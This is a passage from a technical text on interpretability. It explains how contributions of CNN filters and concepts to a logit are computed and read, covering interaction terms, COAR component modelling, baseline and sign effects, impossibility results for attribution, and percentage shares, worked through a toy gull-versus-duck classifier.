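For the unit max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the output is 1 and the Shapley value gives each filter a contribution of 0.5. The linear head 0.25*a* + 0.5*b* has the same logit and the same contributions on this photograph. Both lists of contributions are complete, but the two heads respond differently if *a* drops to zero. The linear head still outputs 0.5, while the unit outputs 0.

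Two features can have an effect together that neither has alone. A list with one number per feature has no entry for this joint effect, so a complete rule has to include it in the features' separate contributions. Showing the effect on its own requires terms for groups of features as well as for single features.

### The interaction term

The economist John Harsanyi introduced such a term in 1963, in a model of bargaining among several players. Now called the Harsanyi dividend, it is the part of a group's effect that its smaller subgroups don't already account for. With *g*(*S*) as in the Shapley formula, and *g*(∅) for the logit at the baseline, the interaction term of a set *S* is

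*I*(*S*) = *g*(*S*) − *g*(∅) − Σ *I*(*T*)

where *T* runs over all smaller, non-empty sets within *S*. A single feature contains no smaller set, so its term is the rise in the logit when that feature alone is added to the baseline. For a pair, the definition gives

*I*(*ab*) = *g*(*ab*) − *g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*) + *g*(∅)

and for a set of any size it expands to

*I*(*S*) = Σ over *T* ⊆ *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *g*(*T*)

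where *T* now also includes the empty set and *S* itself.

Rearranging the first formula shows that all the terms within *S*, including its own, add up to *g*(*S*) − *g*(∅). When *S* contains every feature, this is completeness. Ordinary contributions are only guaranteed to satisfy that case, but here the equality holds for every *S*, so the terms also give the exact logit after any group of features is removed.

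In the unit max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), neither filter raises the output alone, but together they raise it by 1, so the single terms are 0 and the pair term is 1.

In the opposite case, either a gull's head or a gull's wing is enough to bring a unit to its maximum output. The unit computes min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the outputs of the head and wing filters, and both equal 1. Each filter alone raises the unit's output from 0 to 1, so each single term is 1. Together they still give only 1, so the pair term is −1. Removing only one filter doesn't change the output, because the other keeps it at 1. The pair term is negative because the filters' contributions overlap, not because the pair is evidence against a gull.

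| Head | Neither | Only *a* | Only *b* | Both | Term for *a* | Term for *b* | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.25*a* + 0.5*b* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both needed: max(0, *a* + *b* − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either suffices: min(1, *a* + *b*) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In all three heads, each filter has a Shapley value of 0.5. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of *I*(*S*)/|*S*| over all sets *S* that contain it, so each set's term is divided equally among its members. The division is equal because the Shapley value averages over all orders of adding the features. A set's term enters the logit when its last member is added, and each member is last equally often. Each filter therefore gets 0 + 1/2 when both are needed and 1 − 1/2 when either suffices.

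Removal instead counts the full value of every term that includes the feature, which gives 0 + 1 = 1 in the first case and 1 − 1 = 0 in the second. Insertion counts only the feature's own term. A feature's removal score minus its insertion score is therefore the sum of the terms it shares with other features.

Trained networks contain backups of the "either suffices" kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The best method that scores components on the intact network ranks the known backups with an AUC of 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Comparing each component's effect before and after removing the primary components raises the AUC to 0.941. In the two-filter example, *b* has an effect of 0 while *a* is present and 1 once *a* is removed, so the same comparison would give the pair term with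 its sign reversed. The result covers one model and one benchmark, and the method requires a list of the primary components.

Interaction terms depend on the baseline too. A baseline of *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5 puts the unit max(0, *a* + *b* − 2) exactly at its threshold. Raising either filter alone to its actual value adds 0.5 to the output and raising both adds 1, so the pair term is 0. "Both needed" therefore describes this unit only for certain baselines. Sarpong and Commey write that the value function, which defines what a feature's absence means, is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. That choice also determines every interaction term.

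### Two to the power *n*

An exact calculation needs the logit for every set of features, and *n* features have 2ⁿ sets, counting the empty one. Ten features have 1,024 sets, 20 have over a million, and a layer with 512 filters has about 10¹⁵⁴.

A complete list of interaction terms is useful to a reader only if most of them are close to zero, and even a simple rule can produce many that are not. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if it detects blue in any one of ten patches of sky. Each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of patches then has a term of +1 or −1. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses detecting sky from blue patches as an example where interactions are not sparse, and suggests treating such a rule as a single concept.

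### Do trained networks use only a few interactions?

Ren and Gao belong to Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which argues that such cases are exceptions and that a well-trained network's output on a given input comes almost entirely from a few dozen strong interactions. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. The features in these studies are usually parts of the input, such as image patches or words, rather than filters.

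Ren and colleagues tried to prove that we should expect few strong interactions. They assume that no interaction involves more than a certain number of features, that the average output rises as more of the input becomes visible, and that it doesn't collapse when part of the input is hidden. Under these conditions, the number of strong interactions is at most roughly a power of *n*, with an exponent that depends on how fast the output falls as features are hidden. This bound is usually far below 2ⁿ.

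The result was checked on three language models, with ten words per text as features. Of the 1,024 possible terms, an average of 29 to 51 exceeded 5 per cent of the largest one. The proven bound was much looser, at 184 to 293. The proof only covers texts where the average output rises steadily, which were 85 to 90 per cent of those tested. The other texts had more strong terms (43 to 80 on average), but still few compared with 1,024.

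The proof's weak point is cancellation. The average outputs determine only the sum of all terms of a given size, so many large positive and negative terms could offset one another without showing up in the averages. The bound grows as this cancellation increases. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, the group's latest statement of the claim, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) report that the share left after cancellation averages about 0.25 in CNNs. That is enough for a useful bound on most images, even though most of the total effect cancels.

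The 2026 paper also has the most direct evidence on CNNs. It tested VGG-16 and three residual networks, using ten patches in each image, alongside language models and a classifier of 3D shapes. It allowed both AND terms, defined above, which are active when all their features are present, and OR terms, which are active when at least one is. The ten sky patches then need one OR term instead of 1,023 AND terms. On average, 10 to 79 of the 2,048 possible terms were salient, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs on all masked versions of an input with an *R*² of 0.997.

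The same interactions also recur across images. For a residual network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 frequent interactions among nine parts of the face included 83 per cent of the salient ones in an average image. Nine parts allow only 1,024 interactions in total, so the list contains about a tenth of them.

One objection is that the procedure itself favours short lists. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that AND terms alone have a unique solution, but adding OR terms gives twice as many unknowns as measured outputs. To choose one solution, the group's method, described in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), splits each output into an AND share and an OR share so as to minimise the sum of the terms' absolute values. This can't make an arbitrary function sparse, so the low counts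 are still informative. However, they show how short a list can be made to fit, and a longer list might fit the same outputs equally well.

The method may also discard part of the CNN's output as noise. The term for a set *S* adds and subtracts 2^|*S*| outputs, so small fluctuations in the outputs can strongly affect the terms for large sets. Ren and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the variance of random noise by 2^|*S*|, which is 1,024 for a set of ten features. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) therefore includes a step that learns and removes a small noise term. But a trained CNN normally gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, so these fluctuations are part of what it computes.

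Li and Zhang acknowledge that no theory guarantees that a set of features with a strong interaction effect represents a concept meaningful to people.

Almost all this evidence comes from one group. The closest independent test is *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which computes every AND term exactly, with no OR terms and no fitting. Its features are the blocks of two residual networks (ResNets) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each block adds its output to a copy of its input, so when a block is switched off, the copy still passes through. Testing every combination of blocks took 256 runs per image for the eight blocks of ResNet-18 and 65,536 for the 16 blocks of ResNet-34.

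They found that a minority of terms were much larger than the rest, but the small ones still affected the prediction, especially in the deeper network. They call the terms concentrated but "not hard sparse". This doesn't refute the group's claim, because blocks aren't image patches. But it suggests that interactions between parts of a network may not be sparse even when interactions between parts of an image are. Filters are parts of the network, so the same may apply to a split over filters.

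### How nearly additive are real CNNs?

If the interactions between filters were weak, one number per filter would predict the effect of removing any group of them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested this directly. They call the general task component modelling and their additive method COAR (component attribution via regression). For each image, it works as follows:

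1. Choose a random subset of the network's filters, set their weights to zero, run the image and record the output. Repeat this tens of thousands of times.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output as a constant plus one weight for each filter left in place.
3. Draw new random subsets and compare the regression's predictions with the network's actual outputs.

The output is a difference of logits, that of the correct class minus the highest other one.

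| Network and data | Filters | Runs per image | Share removed in the test | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | about 2,300 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| | | | 12.5% | 0.70 |
| | | | 15% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |

(CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.) On the ImageNet network, the best of the four comparison methods was leave-one-out, which removes each filter separately and adds up the effects. It reached 0.34. The others were a gradient-based estimate of leave-one-out, conductance, and the internal influence measure of Leino and colleagues. The comparison favours COAR somewhat, because Shah and colleagues fitted its weights to the same kind of random removal used in the test, while conductance, for example, measures something else.

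A correlation of 0.74 means that the additive weights account for roughly 55 per cent of the variation between subsets, and 0.65 means about 42 per cent. Interactions may not explain all of the rest. The ImageNet regression had fewer than five runs per weight, so some of its error is probably sampling error. On CIFAR-10, with over 20 runs per weight, sampling error seems to matter less, since cutting the runs to a fifth lowered the correlation only from about 0.7 to 0.65.

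A high correlation doesn't show that interactions are absent, either. Suppose that each filter in the two-filter examples has an independent 10 per cent chance of removal. When both filters are needed, the best additive fit gives each a weight of 0.9, because the other filter is usually present and removing either one then reduces the output to 0. The fit's correlation with the true output is 0.97, even though neither filter has any effect without the other. When either filter is enough, the weights are 0.1 and the correlation is 0.43. If both filters are missing, this second fit predicts an output of about 0.8, but the true output is 0.

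The weights therefore depend on how much of the network is usually removed when they are fitted. Shah and colleagues found that weights fitted with 5 per cent of the filters removed were better at predicting the effects of small removals, while weights fitted with 10 per cent removed were better for larger ones. The effects of gentler changes are closer to additive. When they halved the chosen filters' activations in the CIFAR-10 network instead of setting them to zero, the average correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares of filters between 1 and 40 per cent.

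The method also works for a single logit. When it split the logit for an enlarged heart in a ResNet-50 adapted to chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.7 with 5 per cent of the filters removed and 0.6 with 10 per cent.

COAR's weights are not quite contributions in the sense used so far. They cover filters in every layer, so an early filter and the later filters it feeds each get a weight. COAR also fits a constant, and the weights and constant need not add up exactly to the intact network's output.

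The additive weights are still accurate enough to be useful. To change a network's behaviour, Shah and colleagues compare each filter's weights on a few target images with its weights on other images, then remove the filters with the largest differences. Removing eight of the 22,720 filters in the ImageNet network cut its accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66 to 20 per cent while preserving its overall accuracy. Another network, trained on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, did worst on waterbirds shown on land. Removing 210 filters raised accuracy on the worst group from 64 to 83 per cent without lowering average accuracy. These edits test the additive weights on deliberately chosen sets of filters rather than random subsets.

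Later work has mostly addressed the interactions that COAR leaves out. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes COAR as a linear approximation that leaves out the relationships between components, and Shah and colleagues themselves suggest trying non-linear models. In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026), Laatu, Bal and colleagues fit a non-linear model to transformers that classify sprays of particles, and calculate pair and triple interactions from its derivatives. For one architecture, the fitted model explained a median of 99 per cent of the variation in the network's response. But they made small changes to the input particles instead of removing components, and the figure doesn't show how much an additive model would have missed.

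The exact interaction terms of Yan and colleagues suggest that CNNs are not additive. In an additive network, all the weight, measured by the terms' squared sizes, would be on single blocks. Yan and colleagues found the most weight in sets of five blocks out of eight in ResNet-18 and ten out of 16 in ResNet-34. The positions of these peaks are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because unrelated random outputs under different masks would produce peaks at five and six blocks in ResNet-18 and at 11 in ResNet-34. This is because there are many sets of those sizes and their terms amplify fluctuations. The measured peaks may therefore partly reflect erratic outputs from networks with most of their blocks switched off.

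These results are compatible with Shah and colleagues' correlations because COAR's tests on CNNs removed a small share of thousands of filters, whereas Yan and colleagues' masks switch off half of the blocks on average, and each block contains many filters. Yan and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised smooth network, multiplying every block's output by a small factor λ shrinks a *k*-block interaction at least as fast as λᵏ. Scaling down the blocks in the real networks shifted the weight towards smaller sets of blocks, but it substantially changed the predictions.

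## What the sign and the size of a contribution mean

The linear gull head has no interactions, and each filter's contribution is its weight times its activation minus the baseline. Even so, water can count for or against "gull" on the same photograph, depending on the baseline and the classes compared. With a baseline of zero, water contributes 0.4 × 3 = +1.2 to the gull score. If the baseline is the average over a collection of seaside photographs, and that average is 4, water contributes 0.4 × (3 − 4) = −0.4. To explain why the network chose gull over duck, we use the gull score minus the duck score, and water contributes −0.9 to that difference with a baseline of zero.

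### A sign is a comparison

Combining the two choices gives four contributions for one filter on one photograph:

| | Gull logit | Gull logit minus duck logit |
|---|---|---|
| Water at 3, compared with 0 | +1.2 | −0.9 |
| Water at 3, compared with an average of 4 | −0.4 | +0.3 |

All four are correct. The water in this photograph raises the gull logit compared with having no water, but lowers it compared with the average photograph, which has more water. Water raises the duck logit more than the gull logit, so having less water than average favours the gull over the duck.

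The right-hand column differs from the left because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. When contributions are measured from zero, only the extra 0.9 that water gives the duck affects the probabilities. Setting water to zero therefore raises the probability of "gull" from 0.85 to 0.93, even though it lowers the gull logit.

With more than two classes, the sign also depends on which class we compare against. Suppose the network has a third class, "ferry", with a water weight of 0.2. Water then contributes +0.6 to gull over ferry and −0.9 to gull over duck. Subtracting the average logit of all the classes avoids this choice, but the result then depends on which classes the network has. Water contributes −0.1 to gull with all three classes and −0.45 with only gull and duck.

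In a linear head, moving the baseline from zero to the average activation flips the sign of a filter's contribution exactly when the activation is above zero but below average. If a filter's activations on four photographs are 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3, and the sign flips on the first three. With a zero baseline, the contribution of a filter followed by a ReLU has the same sign as its weight on every photograph where the filter responds. With an average baseline, the filter's contributions sum to zero over the photographs used to compute the average, so some have to be negative whatever the weight.

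### How much baselines matter in real networks

Counts of how often signs flip in trained image networks are hard to find. Published comparisons mostly score whole explanations, which shows that the baseline matters but not how many signs it reverses.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses several baselines for integrated gradients and related methods on image classifiers, and the assumptions behind each. It relates the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing.

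*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests how much the choice of baseline matters, using three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18. Its metric, DiffID, is higher when inserting the top-ranked pixels quickly restores the network's confidence and deleting them quickly destroys it. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with the average of each colour channel and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph, so changing the baseline alone nearly doubled the score. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from the baseline to the photograph, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345.

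No baseline seems to be best everywhere. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines and finds that their effects depend on the network. Replacing a zero baseline with uniform random noise raised one quality score from 0.591 to 0.618 for EVA-02, a vision transformer, but lowered it from 0.489 to 0.455 for ResNet-101. Constant baselines, such as all zeros or all ones, gave similar results to one another. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) also found, for tabular data, that the baseline can significantly alter how well attributions separate important features from unimportant ones.

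These scores are only indirect evidence about signs, because a pixel can move far in a ranking without changing sign, while a small move can accompany a sign change if the contribution is close to zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) addresses the sign directly. It describes keeping only absolute values as common practice, and argues that the sign can have a clear meaning only if the baseline is chosen to give it one.

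### Activation, weight and product

When a feature's value is negative, a positive contribution may come from something the network did not detect. Chen and colleagues trained a CNN to estimate 40 facial attributes and explained the logit of one, such as "attractive", using the other 39. Their explainer, a second network, assigns a weight to each attribute on each photograph. An attribute's contribution is its weight times its value, and a negative value means the CNN classified the attribute as absent.

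In one photograph, "goatee" had a negative value but contributed positively to "attractive", so its weight must have been negative. A reader who sees only a positive bar labelled "goatee" would probably conclude that the network associates goatees with attractiveness, when the weight implies the opposite. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their summaries by wording the main reasons as "not chubby" or "no gray hair".

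There are four possible combinations:

| Value | Weight | Contribution | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | present, and counts for the class |
| positive | negative | negative | present, and counts against it |
| negative | positive | negative | absent, though its presence counts for the class |
| negative | negative | positive | absent, and its presence counts against the class |

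Filters followed by a ReLU never have negative activations, so with a zero baseline only the first two rows can occur. An average baseline makes the other two possible, because it replaces the activation with its difference from the average. The absence of a duck's bill, which contributes nothing with a zero baseline, can then count for "gull". If the bill filter had a gull weight of −0.5 and an average activation of 2, an activation of 0 would contribute −0.5 × (0 − 2) = +1.0.

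Several common scores include only one of the two factors. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this to argue that the alternatives to conductance can give the wrong sign. The clearest example is activation alone, which is never negative after a ReLU and so cannot show that a filter lowers the logit.

Their second example concerns internal influence, which averages a unit's slope without multiplying by its activation. The network computes *y* = −*x* and then outputs *y*. Moving *x* from a baseline of 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. The slope of the output with respect to *y* is +1 throughout, so the unit's influence is +1, even though it is the only unit in its layer and the output fell. Internal influence takes its sign from the weight alone, while conductance multiplies the weight by the change in *y* and gives −1. The value of +1 is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because a higher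 *y* would give a higher output, but it is wrong as the unit's share of the change in output.

Gradient times activation uses both factors but takes the slope at a single point, which is why it overshot for the unit max(0, *a* + *b* − 2). Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that it can also get the sign wrong. For instance, suppose that water raises the gull logit up to an activation of 2.1, where the picture looks like a shore, and lowers it beyond that point, where it looks like open sea. One function with this shape is

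*h*(*w*) = *w* − 2 × max(0, *w* − 2.1)

where *w* is the water activation. At *w* = 3 it equals 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, so water has raised the logit by 1.2 since zero. But the slope there is −1, and gradient times activation gives −3.

Dhamdhere and colleagues write that wrong signs also occur in real networks, such as a CNN that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They found that most filters in that network contribute to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both.

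### Signs that the method imposes

Some methods restrict the signs of contributions before using the network's output. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues explained CNNs that recognise animals by the contributions of object parts. Each filter in the last convolutional layer represented a part such as the head, torso or feet. Alongside their pie charts, they report that all object parts contributed positively to the classification score.

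The explainer could not produce negative contributions on any photograph. Each contribution is the product of a weight and an activation. The last step in computing the weight is the function log(1 + *e*ˣ), which is always above zero, and activations after a ReLU are never negative. The rough estimates that guide the weights early in training come from the CNN's gradients, and the researchers replaced negative estimates with zero. The method therefore assumed that no contribution was negative, so the all-positive results are not a finding about the CNNs.

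Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that, because their filters represent parts of the target animal, detecting a head must be positively related to detecting the whole animal. This is plausible, but a network can learn a negative relation. If cats and dogs have similar legs and the training set contains far more dogs, legs could count against "cat".

The assumption is false for the duck logit in the gull network. The terms are +1.0 for the head, −0.5 for the wing and +2.1 for the water, with a bias of −0.6. A split that allows no negative terms could instead give 0.8, 0 and 1.8. With the bias, these still add up to the logit of 2.0, but the split omits the wing's evidence against "duck" and understates the head and water to compensate.

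In the face experiment, the weights could be positive or negative, so the positive contribution that the explainer assigned to a missing goatee was not guaranteed.

### Does a positive contribution mean that more would help?

People often read a contribution as a forecast of how the prediction would change if the feature changed. If water contributed +1.2, they might expect a little more water to raise the gull logit further. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would change a predicted diagnosis.

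*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this reading can fail. For moderately rich classes of models, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

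Three possible effects of water on the gull logit show why. In each, the logit is the sum of water's effect and the separate effects of the other filters, with no interactions.

| Effect of water activation *w* | Contribution at *w* = 3, from zero | Slope at *w* = 3 | Change if *w* rises to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4*w* | +1.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.6*w* − 0.6 × max(0, *w* − 2) | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| *w* − 2 × max(0, *w* − 2.1) | +1.2 | −1 | −0.5 |

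Applied to a head and its filters, the argument has five premises:

1. The contributions are complete.
2. The method is linear and gives credit separately to filters that act separately. Water's contribution then depends only on water's own effect, and completeness forces it to equal that effect at *w* = 3 minus that effect at the baseline.
3. The question is about small changes around the present activation, and the baseline lies outside that range. Averaging over many baselines doesn't help if some of them lie outside it.
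4. The class of possible heads is rich. Whatever a head does near *w* = 3, the class contains another head that does the same there but has different values further away. In a ReLU network, a few extra hidden units are enough.
5. The reader knows the contributions but has no other information about which head in the class produced them.

Under the second premise, the contribution depends only on two points, the baseline and the photograph. Under the fourth, the function can take any shape between and beyond them. The same contribution of +1.2 can therefore come from a head in which more water raises the logit or from one in which more water lowers it.

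Any rule for answering the question from the contributions has some probability *p* of giving the answer "more water raises the logit" when the contribution is +1.2. The rule is then right with probability *p* for the first head in the table and with probability 1 − *p* for the third. So the success rate it can guarantee on heads where the logit rises, plus the rate it can guarantee on heads where it doesn't, is at most 1. A coin toss also achieves a total of 1, without using the contributions.

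The theorem concerns what a reader can infer from an attribution method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does. Some summaries describe a different result, such as Sarpong and Commey's claim that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Taimeskhanov and Garreau are closer when they write that, under assumptions this general, a large positive attribution doesn't establish that the feature is important for the prediction.

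The theorem does not apply to the original gull head, because a class of linear heads fails the fourth premise. In that head, water's contribution divided by water's distance from the baseline is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4, which is the weight and also the slope everywhere. For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to a CNN with global average pooling and one linear layer when the features are its last filters, though it does when the features are pixels.

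For other heads, the result rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that wrong forecasts are common in trained networks. A trained head may be much closer to linear between the baseline and the photograph than its architecture requires. For a nearly linear head, Taimeskhanov and Garreau's bound keeps the contribution close to the slope times the distance, so its sign is a reasonable guide to the effect of a small change. The contributions don't show whether the head is nearly linear, so the reader would need separate evidence of that.

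In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this condition precise. They start with all the functions that are consistent with a model's prediction and keep those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity than the original set, meaning it is less able to fit random labels. SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope at one point does not determine the function even a short distance away. They become informative if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be low.

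The 2025 paper concludes that explanations of single predictions by complex models are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. That seems too sweeping for a split of the logit, because a complete set of contributions still divides the difference between two specific outputs, even if it doesn't predict any others. But the objection holds for the ways people usually want to use explanations.

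A year later, Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards, which present an explanation together with evidence of its stability and plain instructions on which conclusions it supports. For SHAP, the card includes several explanations and information that shows whether the values connect to the prediction, which they can do only if the model has no strong interactions. The researchers designed the cards for tabular data about people, and an equivalent for image features would need its own definition of a small change.

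Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. This is easy for a filter. Raising the water activation from 3 to 3.5 and rerunning the head is enough to tell the three rows of the table apart, and it takes less computation than integrated gradients.

### What one logit is worth

Contributions to a logit have no natural unit, but contributions to a difference of two logits do. With two classes, the difference is the logarithm of the odds that softmax gives them. A contribution of *c* therefore multiplies the odds by *e*ᶜ. For gull over duck:

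| | Contribution to the difference | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Head | +2.0 | 7.39 |
| Wing | +1.0 | 2.72 |
| Water | −0.9 | 0.41 |
| Biases | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| **Total** | **+1.7** | **5.47** |

Odds of 5.47 to 1 correspond to the probability of 0.85. Contributions to the gull logit alone can't be converted to changes in the odds in the same way. Water added 1.2 to the gull logit, which would have multiplied the odds of "gull" by 3.3 if the duck logit had stayed the same. But water raised the duck logit by more, so it cut the odds to 0.41 times what they would have been.

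Equal contributions can change the probability by very different amounts. One extra logit in the gull's favour raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the classes were tied, from 0.85 to 0.94 on this photograph, and from 0.99 to 0.996 if the network was already almost certain. Statements such as "the head added 20 percentage points" therefore need care, because the figure depends on which other contributions have already been included.

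Sizes are also hard to compare between networks. Doubling every weight and bias in a linear head doubles every contribution, which makes the network more confident but doesn't change the class it picks for any photograph. A head contribution of 3.0 in one CNN and 6.0 in another could therefore reflect a difference in confidence rather than in how much the networks rely on heads. Even within one network, the odds are those the network assigns, so if it is overconfident, a factor of 7.39 overstates the strength of the evidence.

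### Percentages and cancellation

Percentages appear to solve the problem of units, but those reported by Chen and colleagues leave out the explainer's constant term, and the method made them all positive. For one photograph of a bird, they report that the torso contributed 47.4 per cent, the head 17.8, the joint between them 15.1, the joint between body and tail 10.1, the wing 7.1, and the legs and feet 2.5. These add up to 100.

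Percentages are harder to interpret when some contributions are positive and others negative. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −4, for a total of 1. Dividing each contribution by the total gives 500 per cent and −400 per cent. Dividing each absolute value by their sum, 9, gives 56 and 44 per cent.

| Contributions | Total | Share of the total | Share by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and −4 | +1 | 500% and −400% | 56% and 44% |
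| +4.5 and −4 | +0.5 | 900% and −800% | 53% and 47% |
| +4 and −5 | −1 | −400% and 500% | 44% and 56% |
| +5 and +4 | +9 | 56% and 44% | 56% and 44% |

Shares of the total preserve the ratios between the features' contributions, but they become very large as the total approaches zero and are undefined when it is zero. Near zero, a change of 0.5 in one contribution can raise its share from 500 to 900 per cent. The shares also don't show the sign of the total. When the total is negative, as in the third row, the feature that raised the logit gets a negative percentage.

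Shares by absolute value never exceed 100%, but they don't show whether contributions cancel. The first and last rows have the same shares, although the two features nearly cancel in one row and reinforce each other in the other. Adding a plus or minus sign to each share would distinguish the rows, but a reader still couldn't recover the size of the logit. A photograph that the network only barely classifies as "gull" can have the same shares as one that it classifies with near certainty.

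Both kinds of share depend on the baseline, so a feature's share can change even when its own contribution does not. In the gull example with a zero baseline, the head contributes 3.0 of 4.7, or 64 per cent. Changing only water's baseline from 0 to 4 changes water's contribution from +1.2 to −0.4 and the total from 4.7 to 3.1. The head still contributes 3.0, but its share rises to 97 per cent. As a share of the full gull logit of 3.7, which includes the bias, the head's contribution is 81 per cent.

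Contributions can also cancel before they are converted to percentages. A CNN's last convolutional layer may have 512 filters, and a report on object parts has to combine them. Chen and colleagues add up the contributions of all the filters that a person has assigned to the same part. If the weights could take either sign, two head filters at +3 and −2 would add up to a head contribution of +1, the same as a single filter at +1, though the network computed something different. Their positive weights prevent this kind of cancellation, but a part's share still depends on how many filters it has. A torso with many filters can have a large share even if each contributes little.

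## From filters to named concepts, and what the concepts leave out

The names of the gull network's three filters were chosen for the example. A filter in a trained CNN has only a number, and it often responds to a mixture of parts and textures. To report what the head or the wing contributed, researchers have to connect those words to the network's activations. They have several ways to do this, which differ most in how they treat the part of the logit not assigned to any named concept.

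### Filters trained to respond to one part

The most direct way to get named concepts is to train filters that each respond to one part of an object, and then label them. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) adds a term to the training loss for the last convolutional layer. On each image, this term pushes a filter's feature map towards either a single peak or no activation. A texture usually repeats across an image while a part appears once, so the filters tend to learn parts without any part labels. The technique is incompatible with the skip connections in residual networks.

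The researchers named the filters afterwards. For one set of animal photographs, they labelled every filter by hand. For a set of bird photographs, they named each filter after the nearest of four landmarks: breast, forehead, nape and tail. A filter that responded to feet would therefore get one of those four names.

A part's contribution is the sum of the terms of its filters:

*c*(part *m*) = Σ over filters *d* of *A*ₘ𝒹 × *g*𝒹 × *x*𝒹

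Here *x*𝒹 is the filter's activation, *g*𝒹 is the slope of the logit with respect to it, and *A*ₘ𝒹 is 1 if filter *d* has the label *m* and 0 otherwise. Since each filter has exactly one label, the parts add up to the same total however the labels are assigned, so checking completeness can't reveal a wrong label. If someone labelled the gull network's water filter "wing", the list would show 3.0 for the head and 1.7 for the wing, and the sum would still be 4.7.

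The terms are also approximate. The head in these networks has several layers and takes whole feature maps as input, so the slope can differ between positions. Zhang and colleagues multiply the map's total activation by the average slope. Suppose a filter has an activation of 4 in one of four cells and 0 in the others, and the slope is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Gradient times activation gives 4 × 1 = 4, but the total times the average slope gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.

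To explain many images at once, the researchers group images with similar slopes and give each group one set of weights. With the broadest groups of bird images, a part's contribution differed from the effect of removing its filters by an average of 1.3 per cent of the mean score. The printed formula averages signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Compared filter by filter, the group's contributions overlapped with the image's own by only 0.21 to 0.47, depending on the network, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers concede that their filters match parts only roughly, and that unrelated things may activate the filters in a few difficult images.

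### Writing a class's weights as named directions

A concept may correspond to a combination of filters rather than a single one, which makes it a direction in feature space, the space with one axis per filter. Zhou and colleagues use such directions in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition*, which leaves the network unchanged. Using 30,000 images in which people had outlined objects and parts, they trained a linear classifier for each of 660 concepts to detect it from the activations at a given position. Each classifier's weights, centred and scaled to length 1, are that concept's vector *q*.

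The next step writes the class's weight vector *w* as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a residual *r*:

*w* = *s*₁*q*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*q*ₙ + *r*

The coefficients *s* are those that make the residual as short as possible. Multiplying both sides by the activations *z* and adding the bias gives the logit:

logit = bias + *s*₁(*q*₁ · *z*) + … + *s*ₙ(*q*ₙ · *z*) + *r* · *z*

In the gull network, *w* is (1.5, 0.5, 0.4) and *z* is (2, 1, 3). Suppose the dictionary holds two concepts, "bird" with the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "sea" with the vector (0, 0, 1). The best coefficients are 1.5 and 0.4, which leave a residual of (0.3, −0.4, 0).

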